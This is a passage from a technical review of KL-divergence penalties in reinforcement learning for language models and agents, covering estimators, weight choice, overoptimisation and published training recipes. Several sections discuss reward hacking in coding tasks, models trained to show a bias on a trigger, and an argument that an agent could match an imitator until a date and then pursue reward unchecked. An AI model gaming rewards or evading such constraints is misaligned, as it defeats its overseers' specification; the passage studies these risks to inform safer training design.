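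Designers can also keep the agent-first order and widen the reference policy. *SAGE* (2026) does this with a guide function that reshapes the reference distribution. On mathematical reasoning, this improved both the success rate of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Reshaping the reference also changes the unwritten specification, so designers need to audit the reshaped policy as well as the original.

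### Whether the agent-first order causes loss of diversity

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. A common explanation is that the agent-first order is "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates the policy on one cluster of good answers and drops the others. The reference-first order is supposed to cover all the clusters.

*TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, puts this claim into formulas that compare the policy with a target distribution. An answer the policy never gives adds zero to the agent-first sum, so *TMPO* concludes that the policy can collapse onto a single mode without penalty. The three-action example shows why this is wrong. The dropped action contributes nothing, but its probability moves to the remaining action, whose term rises to 0.69. *TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality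 to show that a small target-first divergence keeps every probability close to its target, and presents this as an advantage over the agent-first order, although the inequality holds in both orders.

The intuition comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the agent-first divergence puts the curve on one peak, and minimising the divergence in the other order spreads it across both. When they replaced the bell curve with a flexible distribution, both orders reproduced the two peaks. Large neural networks are closer to the flexible case.

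However, the target itself may have only one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings produce such targets in either order, so an agent can lose diversity because training succeeded. One cause is that actions with equal rewards keep the ratio of their reference probabilities. Dividing the reference-first formula for one such action by the formula for another again leaves only that ratio. If two correct solutions earn 1 each and the reference policy favours one by 15 to 1, the optimal agent favours it by 15 to 1 in both orders, at any β.

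The other cause is a small difference in reward combined with a light penalty. In the agent-first order, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, which effectively disappears.

The order matters more here than the paper's main conclusion suggests. In the reference-first order, the same numbers give odds of about 200 to 1. More generally, an action whose reward falls short of the best by Δ keeps at least β/(β + Δ) of its reference probability. Neither policy makes both answers common, which is how GX-Chen and colleagues define success. But an agent that tries an answer once in 200 attempts can still learn that the answer has become useful, unlike one that tries it once in 10⁴³ attempts.

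Other work credits the KL penalty with preventing collapse. Korbak and colleagues argued this in 2022, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as 10⁻⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful account, in which maximising expected reward causes the collapse and the KL term only opposes it, so designers have to tune the penalty carefully. The evidence therefore doesn't support blaming the agent-first order for the collapse. Designers can predict the loss of diversity from the reward differences, the reference probabilities and β.

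GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method, MARA, sets a reward threshold for good answers and picks the good answer z that is most likely under the reference policy. Every good answer y receives the reward r(z) + β ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), which exactly cancels the reference policy's preference for z. In the 15-to-1 example at β = 0.1, the rarer solution receives an extra reward of 0.27, and the optimal agent gives both solutions equally often. They report that MARA improved the quality and diversity of answers from language models and of molecules from chemical models.

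MARA also removes the human preferences among high-reward behaviours, which designers often want the penalty to preserve. In the coding task, the reference policy solved the problem honestly three times as often as it used a hack. If there were one honest program and one hack, MARA would raise the hack's share of successes from 25 to 50 per cent. MARA suits tasks where every answer above the threshold is acceptable.

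### Situations the demonstrations never reached

A penalty also depends on the situations in which it compares the two policies, and designers can limit these to recorded situations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, point out that the reference-first order then needs no model of the expert. Designers can average −ln π(a) over the recorded actions, which differs from the divergence only by a constant. The agent-first order would require the probability that the expert would have taken the agent's action, which a list of demonstrations doesn't contain.

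Papadopoulos and Vouros used this approach to teach agents constraints that the demonstrators obeyed but the reward left out. Its weakness is that it compares agents with people only in recorded situations, so an agent could match people perfectly in all of those and behave differently everywhere else.

The usual penalty instead compares the agent with a policy cloned from the demonstrations, so it has a value in every situation the agent reaches. Far from the demonstrations, however, the clone's predictions are guesses. Rudner, Lu and colleagues showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) that such guesses can make training slow, unstable and ineffective.

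They studied robots with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint. For each situation, the cloned policy gives a bell curve with a mean μ₀, its best guess at the human action, and a standard deviation σ₀, which should reflect how uncertain the guess is. If the agent's mean is μ, the agent-first KL contains the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²).

Suppose the agent's mean differs from the clone's by 0.2. This term is 0.02 nats if σ₀ is 1, 2 nats if it is 0.1, and 200 nats if it is 0.01. The gradient that pulls the agent towards the clone also grows by a factor of 100 for each tenfold fall in σ₀.

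An uncertain clone should therefore have a large σ₀, but Rudner and colleagues found the opposite. Cloning adjusts the network to make the recorded actions likely, and nothing keeps σ₀ large elsewhere. For a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, σ₀ was small along the demonstrations, fell almost to zero away from them, and kept shrinking there as cloning continued. As a result, the penalty became strongest away from the demonstrations, where the clone was the worst guide to human behaviour.

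Setting a minimum for σ₀ stops the penalty from growing without bound, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards a poor guess. Bell curves with heavier tails reduced the damage without removing it. Rudner and colleagues instead cloned the demonstrations with a Gaussian process, a non-parametric method that bases each prediction on how similar the new situation is to the recorded ones. Its σ₀ is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them. Agents trained with this reference policy significantly outperformed the best earlier methods on a range of simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

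The remedy also affects safety. Where σ₀ is large, the penalty hardly depends on what the agent does, so the reward almost entirely determines its behaviour. That is better than following a confident bad guess, but designers can't expect human-like behaviour in situations missing from the recordings. The experiments covered only continuous actions, but a clone that chooses from a fixed list could make a similar mistake by putting nearly all its probability on one action in an unfamiliar situation.

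### What theory promises

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses an agent that clones an expert and then learns under an agent-first penalty towards the clone. It proves an upper limit on how much trial and error the agent needs to come within ε of the best possible reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to 1/(ε²N), where N is the number of demonstrations, while comparable limits without demonstrations are proportional to 1/ε². Ten times as many demonstrations therefore cut the limit to about a tenth.

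The distance between the expert and the clone shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the expert's own behaviour incurs only a small penalty. Designers can therefore raise β in proportion to εN and still be sure that the optimal policy under the penalty earns nearly as much as the expert. A heavier penalty also makes learning faster, because the trial and error needed is proportional to 1/(βε), which becomes 1/(ε²N) when β is proportional to εN.

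For environments with a finite number of situations, the proof uses a clone that avoids the problem Rudner and colleagues found. If n demonstrations reached a situation with A possible actions, and people took action a in n_a of them, the clone takes action a with probability (n_a + 1)/(n + A). For example, if eight drivers reached a situation with two possible actions and all of them braked, the clone brakes with probability 9/10. If no driver had reached that situation, the clone would take each action with probability 1/2.

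The guarantee assumes that the expert is already close to optimal, and the limit grows with the number of situations, so it has little direct bearing on a language model or a car in traffic. It also measures success by the reward alone, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still ignore every human habit that the reward doesn't cover. The paper proves a similar result for rewards learned from human preferences.

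### Estimating the penalty from samples

For a language model, nobody can calculate the KL divergence over whole texts exactly, because there are too many possible texts. Software estimates it from the tokens the agent actually produces. If ρ = π_ref(a)/π(a) for a sampled token, the common estimators are

- k1 = −ln ρ
- k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Suppose the reference policy chooses tokens A and B equally often, and the agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time. The true KL divergence, with the agent's distribution as the first argument, is 0.0201 nats.

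| Sampled token | Agent's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0157 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.223 | 0.0249 | 0.0269 |
| Average | | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true value, and k2 is slightly off. A single k1 estimate can be ten times too large or negative, whereas k3 is never negative and stays close to the true value, so many programmers prefer it. This advantage depends on the two policies being similar. When the probability of A is 90 per cent, k3 varies as much as k1.

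But training uses the gradient of the penalty, which is the rate at which the penalty changes as the policy changes. An estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. In this example, the true divergence rises at a rate of 0.405 per unit increase in the probability of A, so the penalty should push that probability back towards one half. Changing the probability affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each token and how often the agent produces each token.

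Updating the agent changes both how often each token is sampled and the KL estimate computed from the tokens, but software usually accounts for only one of these effects. When designers add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the software differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, which leaves out the change in how often they occur. When designers subtract the estimate from the reward, the learning algorithm treats it as a fixed number, which leaves out the change in the estimate itself. For k1, this second effect averages zero, so subtracting it from the reward still gives the correct result. For the same reason, adding k1 to the loss produces an average gradient of zero and doesn't pull the agent towards the reference policy.

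Shah and colleagues tested four combinations by training the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The table shows their results alongside the average gradients in the two-token example.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient (correct value 0.405) | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.405 | Stable, best test results |
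| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.011 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.417 | Stable, lower test results |
| k2 in the loss | 0.405 | Not tested |

With k3 in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the agent slightly away from the reference policy. The gradient for a single decision is exactly right with k2 in the loss, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. For a whole text, that gradient still omits how an early token changes the penalties on later ones.

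Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better test results for both models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the sciences. These scores support k1 in the reward as the default, but they measure correct answers, not how well each option preserves behaviour that the reward ignores.

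The gradient of k3 in the loss is close to the correct value here, but Shah and colleagues show that, for each token, it is the gradient of the reference-first KL. Using k3 in the loss is standard in GRPO, so a team may write the agent-first formula in its paper but train with the reference-first penalty. In the lorry example, that penalty would put the agent on the hard shoulder 45 per cent of the time at β = 0.1.

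Such a team may not get the full protection for common human behaviour either. If the reference policy uses a token half the time and the agent's probability for it has fallen to 0.001, the agent samples it about once in a thousand times. When it does, ρ is 500 and the correction is very large, but most small batches don't contain the token and so provide no correction.

In large training runs, the agent often learns from texts that a slightly older version of it wrote. None of the four combinations then gives an unbiased gradient for whole texts. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, and k1 in the reward again scored higher.

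To correct for individual tokens, designers multiply each estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability under the older version that produced it, then add the result to the loss. Because this ratio changes with the policy, differentiating it restores the missing effect. Correcting for a whole text means multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and for long texts this product varies too much to be practical.

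A designer can test an implementation on the two-token example before a long run. With the agent at 60 per cent and β = 1, the average gradient from the KL term alone should be 0.405 for the agent-first order and 0.417 for the reference-first order. The two orders are easier to tell apart at 90 per cent, where the correct values are 2.2 and 4.4.

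## Setting the weight of the penalty

A correctly implemented penalty still needs a weight, β. If β is high, the agent copies the reference policy, including its mistakes, while a low β lets the proxy reward (the reward the agent trains on, as distinct from what the designers want) determine almost all of its behaviour.

Suppose a cloned driver crashes on 2 per cent of journeys, and a safe arrival earns a reward 1 higher than a crash. If a whole journey counts as one action, the optimal policy at β = 1 divides the odds of a crash by 2.7, leaving a crash rate of 0.7 per cent. At β = 0.1 it divides them by 22,000, and about one journey in a million ends in a crash. The designers need β below 0.19 to bring the crash rate below one in 10,000, and above 0.029 to stop the driver behind the lorry from choosing the hard shoulder more often than waiting.

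In general, to divide the odds of a mistake by K, the weight must be at most G/ln K, where G is the reward that the mistake loses. To preserve a human preference of k to 1 against an action that earns Δ more reward, the weight must be at least Δ/ln k. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no weight can meet both conditions. In the driving example, this would happen if the reward advantage of the hard shoulder rose from 0.2 to 1.3. The designers would then have to change the reward or clone the behaviour of better drivers.

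### Why a weight does not transfer between projects

The right β depends on the scale of the rewards and the length of an episode. If an agent departs from its reference policy by 0.01 nats per token, the total is 0.24 nats for a text of 24 tokens and 164 nats for one of 16,384. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 for the short text and 16 for the long one, far more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer. This helps explain why teams that train models to reason at length use very small weights or none.

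Some training methods also rescale the reward. Standard GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of rewards across attempts at the same problem. The gap between passing and failing grows from 1 to 2 if 8 of 16 attempts pass, and to 4.1 if only one does. The same β is therefore about half as strong relative to the reward on the harder problem, and hacks often make up the largest share of successes on hard problems.

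Nor can a team copy a weight from a project that used a different order of the two policies or a different estimator.

### Fixed weights, targets, budgets and schedules

The simplest method is to fix β before training. This limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The agent could copy the reference policy and incur no penalty, so at the optimum its penalty never exceeds the extra reward it earns. If D is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, the KL divergence is at most D/β. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar limit for piKL, the search method later used in the Diplodocus agents. With a reward of 0 or 1, the limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1 but 10,000 nats at β = 0.0001, which rules out almost nothing. A fixed weight also fails if the agent discovers an exploit whose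 reward outweighs the penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β. After each round, the controller multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e, where e is the relative error (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. β therefore rises when the policy is further from the reference than the target and falls when it is closer, by at most 2 per cent a round. Raising β tenfold takes more than 116 rounds, which may be too slow if the policy changes quickly. The target can also be too high. If 2 nats are enough to do a task well and the target is 8, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy reaches 8, and much of the additional reward may come from flaws in the reward function.

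A hard KL budget sets a maximum without pushing the agent to reach it. The best policy under a budget has the same form as before, with β set to whatever value makes the KL divergence equal to the budget. In the lorry example, a budget of 0.08 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.1. If the designers later double all the rewards, the budget still gives that policy, whereas keeping β at 0.1 raises use of the hard shoulder from 0.6 to 3 per cent. But a budget limits only the total KL divergence, so the agent can use all of it on one decision. With 8 nats, it can always take one action that people take once in 3,000 times. A budget that suits short texts may also be far too tight for long ones.

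A schedule changes the weight during training. Baker and colleagues, for example, gradually relaxed the penalty on their Minecraft agent. This approach suits a penalty meant to help the agent explore. It fails if the penalty fades before the agent has put the human skills to use, which may happen when the agent learns more slowly than the designers expected. If the schedule ends at zero, the penalty also stops steering the agent towards human behaviour when other behaviours earn the same reward.

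### How the weight affected play in Diplomacy, chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues tested several weights in no-press Diplomacy. On each turn, their agent started with up to 30 orders for each player, those to which a cloned policy gave the highest probability. It estimated their value with a network trained on human games, then searched for a good policy under the penalty. They measured how often the agent predicted the orders people gave in 226 games, and how well it scored in 700 games against six copies of the clone.

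With a weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much, taking about 20 per cent of the points, where an equal share would be 14 per cent. With a weight of 0.001, it predicted human orders less accurately but played better. Compared with search without a penalty, this lighter penalty raised the score by about 5 per cent and prediction accuracy by about 6 per cent.

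The evidence that the penalty makes an agent stronger is weaker against a wider range of opponents. In games among eight kinds of agent, the one with a weight of 0.001 averaged 32.9 per cent and the best agent without a penalty averaged 31.3 per cent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The difference is suggestive but could be due to chance. The search without a penalty also chose only from orders that were likely under the clone's policy, so human data restrained it too. These experiments therefore don't show how a search over all legal orders would have compared. DORA, which learned without human data, predicted only 29 per cent of human orders.

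For chess and Go, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on promising moves. The constant c_puct controls how strongly the search favours moves to which the clone gives high probability. For a fixed amount of search, c_puct acts approximately as the weight of a reference-first KL penalty. The table shows how often the search's top move matched the human's, with standard errors of about 0.1 points or less.

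| People predicted | Clone alone | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

In every row, the agent predicted people's moves better than the clone did at a moderate weight, and worse at the lowest weight. With some settings that improved prediction, the agent also won more than 90 per cent of its games against the clone. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead, which a clone without search imitates poorly. The best weight for predicting chess moves was lower for stronger players, as one would expect if they respond to smaller differences between moves.

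### When a moderate weight costs no strength

With a perfect reward and perfect search, a penalty can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, because the agent could have chosen the same policy without it. A penalty can improve play when the search or its value estimates are wrong. A strange move may look slightly better than a common one only because the network overestimates it. The penalty keeps the common move more likely unless the apparent advantage exceeds β ln k, where k is how many times more often humans play the common move than the strange one. In Diplomacy, the value network had learned from human games, so its estimates were probably most reliable near human play.

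A moderate weight therefore probably won't weaken the agent if people already choose good actions fairly often and the true advantage of the best actions is large compared with β ln k. It also helps if the other players expect human behaviour. The weight does weaken the agent when success depends on actions that people almost never take. In Diplomacy, the agent with a weight of 0.1 predicted people as accurately as the clone did, but gained less strength than it did with a weight of 0.001.

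### True reward rises and then falls

In these games, the score measured success. A language model trained by RLHF relies instead on a reward model, which becomes less reliable as the language model's outputs move away from the texts the reward model was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

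The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The whole gain has disappeared at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. Because KL is the square of d, an agent that continues to about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak is back where it started, provided that the formula still holds there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO-style methods, which have no separate reward model.

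With larger reward models and more comparisons, the decline started at a higher KL divergence or was more gradual. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. So a KL divergence that is safe with one reward model may be too large with another.

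Gao and colleagues also tried several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A run with a penalty settled at some KL divergence, and a run without one had the same gold score when it passed that value, so for the gold score the penalty worked like stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that the result could be sensitive to other training settings. They set the weight to zero for their remaining experiments, though PPO's limit on each update still slowed the policy's movement.

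This finding covers only what the gold model rewards, and two policies with the same gold score and KL divergence can differ in habits that it does not score. A penalty protects those habits at the optimum, but early stopping may not, as Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments showed. Early stopping is thus a fair substitute for a penalty when the concern is that the reward model will become unreliable, but a poor one when the reference policy is supposed to specify behaviour.

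A tight limit can also cause problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models with small KL budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length. Designers can look for the peak by saving copies of the agent at several distances and asking people to compare their answers. If people stop preferring the later copies while the proxy score is still rising, the weight is too low or training has gone on too long.

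### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A KL divergence of 2 or 20 nats means little by itself. Best-of-n sampling gives it a scale. The reference policy writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no training at all. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from the reference policy of

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive this formula by ranking each answer by F, the share of reference answers that score lower. Picking the best of n answers multiplies the probability density at rank F by nF^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, ln n + (n − 1) ln F, over the answers picked. The average of ln F over those answers is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

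| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula is exact when no two answers tie, and otherwise gives an upper limit. For example, if half the answers pass a test, picking the best of 16 almost always gives a pass. That policy is only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, from the reference policy, because it treats all passing answers alike.

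Designers can find the average reward of best-of-16 sampling and measure how far a trained agent has drifted when it earns the same reward. If the agent needs 10 nats, far more than best-of-16 does, most of that drift was unnecessary for the reward, and something else about its behaviour has probably changed. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise. Some changes increase KL without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

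### Whether a heavier penalty prevents forgetting

Training a model for one purpose can damage its other abilities, and a larger β does not always prevent this. Ouyang and colleagues tested it in 2022, when RLHF had made their models worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension. Raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, did not repair the damage and greatly reduced the reward. Continuing to train the model on some of its pretraining text worked much better, with only a small loss of reward.

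The failure may seem odd given the later results in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared how much models forgot when fine-tuned on new tasks by supervised and reinforcement learning. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted how much they forgot under both methods. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to find solutions close to the original model, even without an explicit penalty.

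But penalising a good predictor of damage doesn't always prevent the damage. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to show a bias when a trigger appears. Adding an agent-first KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 to supervised fine-tuning changed domain knowledge scores by 0.015, 0.002 and −0.009 for three biases, all within the noise. These averages cover only one to three successful runs per condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

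One likely reason for such results is that the penalty compares the two policies only on the texts that come up in training. If those texts contain no reading-comprehension questions, the penalty does not directly protect the model's ability to answer them. A designer who wants to keep an ability should test it separately and include examples of it in training.

### Penalties in training with verifiable rewards

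RLHF teams needed to limit how far the policy drifted from the reference policy because their reward models failed when it drifted far. An automatic check of a mathematical answer is equally reliable however far the policy has drifted, and several recent teams have reduced the KL penalty or dropped it.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction "is not necessary". This shows that a penalty would hinder learning, but not that the drift is harmless. Qwen2.5-32B scored 50 per cent on a mathematics competition with the recipe, compared with 30 per cent with basic GRPO, but the paper's step-by-step comparison attributes the gain to other changes and does not test removing the penalty.

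*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, also drops the penalty to allow larger changes, and states that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. This claim covers more than automatically checked tasks, since about a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning model are general chat, where another language model judges the answers. The report also found that training on one domain led to over-optimisation and that mixing domains prevented it. The variety of tasks may therefore have prevented some of the over-optimisation that the penalty would otherwise have limited.

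*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by domain. DeepSeek found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. It also corrected the k3 estimator, which occasionally produced very large updates. Those updates may account for some of the harm that others attribute to the penalty.

*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues for keeping a small penalty. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions at β = 0.0001. Without a penalty or any other remedy, the model's output became much less varied early in training, which left the model with little to explore. The small penalty slowed this decline. The paper suggests that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to raw pretrained models. NVIDIA's model had already learned to write coherent reasoning, so its reference policy was worth staying near.

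| Recipe | Penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None | Reasoning models move far from their starting point |
| *Olmo 3* | None | Allows larger updates without over-optimisation or instability |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain, weak or absent for mathematics | Different domains benefit from different strengths |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001, with resets of the reference policy | Preserves variety and stability in long training |

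The resets follow a method called ProRL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the growing distance from a fixed reference policy comes to dominate the objective and stalls learning after a few hundred steps. ProRL therefore replaces the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the agent. When the NVIDIA researchers simply extended their first run, its score on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. They also reset the optimiser's internal state each time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new reference policy contributed.

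As with a trust region, k stages at weight β, with the reference policy reset between stages, have the same theoretical optimum as one stage at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this with a learned reward. After 1,200 steps, training with resets reached roughly the predicted proxy reward, but the true reward was significantly higher than in a single stage. The researchers think the path of training explains the difference, since the optimum is the same. Resets can improve performance, but each one makes the agent's current behaviour, including any hacks, part of the new reference policy.

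### Whether the penalty confines a model to its old abilities

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that trained models do better with one attempt at each problem, but that their base models solve more problems when both get many attempts. The ProRL researchers replied with problems that the trained model solved but the base model never did, however many attempts it got. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the range of problems a model can solve can both shrink and expand at different stages of training. Its analysis leaves out the KL term for simplicity.

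The KL penalty can confine the model only if its weight, β, is large enough. Suppose a base model finds a correct solution once in a million attempts, and success earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by 22,000 but still succeeds only 2 per cent of the time. At β = 0.0001, making success almost certain incurs a negligible penalty of 0.0014, but the model still has almost nothing to learn from because it almost never samples the solution. Lowering β further would not help, but easier practice problems or better exploration might.

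### What the designers lose without the penalty

If designers want the penalty only to preserve variety, they have other options. The NVIDIA researchers found that *DAPO*'s looser limit on raising the probability of rare tokens and a bonus that switched on when variety fell below a target also slowed the loss of variety. Neither method contains information about what people do, so neither can replace the reference policy as a specification.

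Published recipes contain hand-written rules for some traits that a reference policy might otherwise have supplied. *DAPO* deducts reward for texts that are too long. *DeepSeek-V3.2* penalises length and rewards the model for keeping to one language. In the third of NVIDIA's training runs, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to end them, so the researchers added a penalty for answers that did not end properly. Some of these rules also save computing time, but they show that a check for correct answers leaves out many requirements.

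NVIDIA's model developed this habit even with a KL penalty. At β = 0.0001, a reward advantage of 0.001 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 22,000. Teams that keep a weight this small for stability therefore can't expect the penalty to specify much of the task.

A heavier penalty would not guarantee good behaviour either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses automatic checks that accept some wrong answers, and shows that staying close to the reference policy limits how much the rate of hacking can change but does not determine whether it rises or falls. The penalty keeps hacking rare only if it was rare in the reference policy and the KL divergence stays small. Removing the penalty takes away this limit, which matters most when the reference policy behaves well and the check does not cover everything.

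Designers who set a different penalty weight for each domain need to consider how much the reward leaves out, as well as how accurate it is. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem covers most of what users want. Unit tests may measure a program's output just as accurately but still miss whether the agent deleted someone's files along the way. Both rewards are verifiable, but the coding agent needs a stronger penalty or additional rules.

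## Testing whether the agent can satisfy the penalty and still misbehave

A designer who has chosen a reference policy and a KL budget can calculate how much misbehaviour the budget allows. The calculation works for any event that either happens during an episode or doesn't, such as a crash, a deleted file or an insult.

### The most that a budget allows

Making an event certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the event's probability under the reference policy. An agent limited to 10 nats per episode can therefore make certain anything that the reference policy does in at least one episode in 22,000. It can make rarer events more likely, but not certain.

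Suppose the agent raises the probability of an event from p to q. Sorting episodes into those with the event and those without it discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this rule, the data-processing inequality, to compare how often two policies solve a problem. For any event, the rule gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

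The highest possible q is the value at which the right-hand side equals the budget. An agent can reach it by changing only how often the event happens. The table gives this maximum for events of different rarity under the reference policy.

| Budget per episode | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |
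| 20 nats | 100% | 100% | 97% |

An event's rarity under the base policy gives less protection than one might expect. With a KL budget of 1 nat, making the event a million times rarer lowers the maximum probability the agent can give it by only about three quarters.

A weighted penalty is usually stricter than this worst case. In the earlier example of a solution found once in a million attempts, with β = 0.1, the optimal agent raises the probability of that solution to only 2 per cent, because each further nat of divergence must add at least 0.1 of reward. A hard budget does not penalise divergence below its limit, so the agent has no reason to leave any of the budget unused.

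### Close to the imitator but far from the people

In this calculation, p is the probability under the reference policy, which may be higher than the rate among people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent would exploit the difference. The problem could affect many systems, since the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026.

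Suppose no driver ever reverses along a motorway, but a cloned policy gives reversing a probability of one in a million. Cloning minimises KL(people‖clone), which here is only 0.000001 nats, so the clone seems almost perfect. If an agent reverses on one journey in a thousand, KL(agent‖clone) is also only 0.006 nats. But KL(agent‖people) is infinite, because the agent does something people never do. An agent can therefore stay close to a clone that closely matches people and still be far from human behaviour.

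Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem remains even with ideal cloning, by an imitator that considers every computer program that could be producing the human actions. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. Programs that predict the recorded actions well then gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, would need unlimited computing power, but theorists use it as a model of careful, open-minded reasoning.

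Suppose all the recordings of human drivers date from before 2030. One program describes people who drive normally, and another describes people who drive normally until the end of 2029 and then do whatever earns the agent's reward. Both fit the recordings equally well, so no amount of data from before 2030 can favour the first over the second. The second has less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions took 20 bits, its weight would be 2^(−20) times that of the first, or about a millionth.

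From 1 January 2030, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of roughly one in a million to pure reward-seeking. An agent can copy the imitator until that date, which adds nothing to its KL divergence, and then switch to reward-seeking. The switch adds at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, however long the episode continues.

The general theorem covers any event that happens for the first time. After such an event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a bound. The bound depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, and on a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. It does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved, so it holds even if they would never have done what the agent does.

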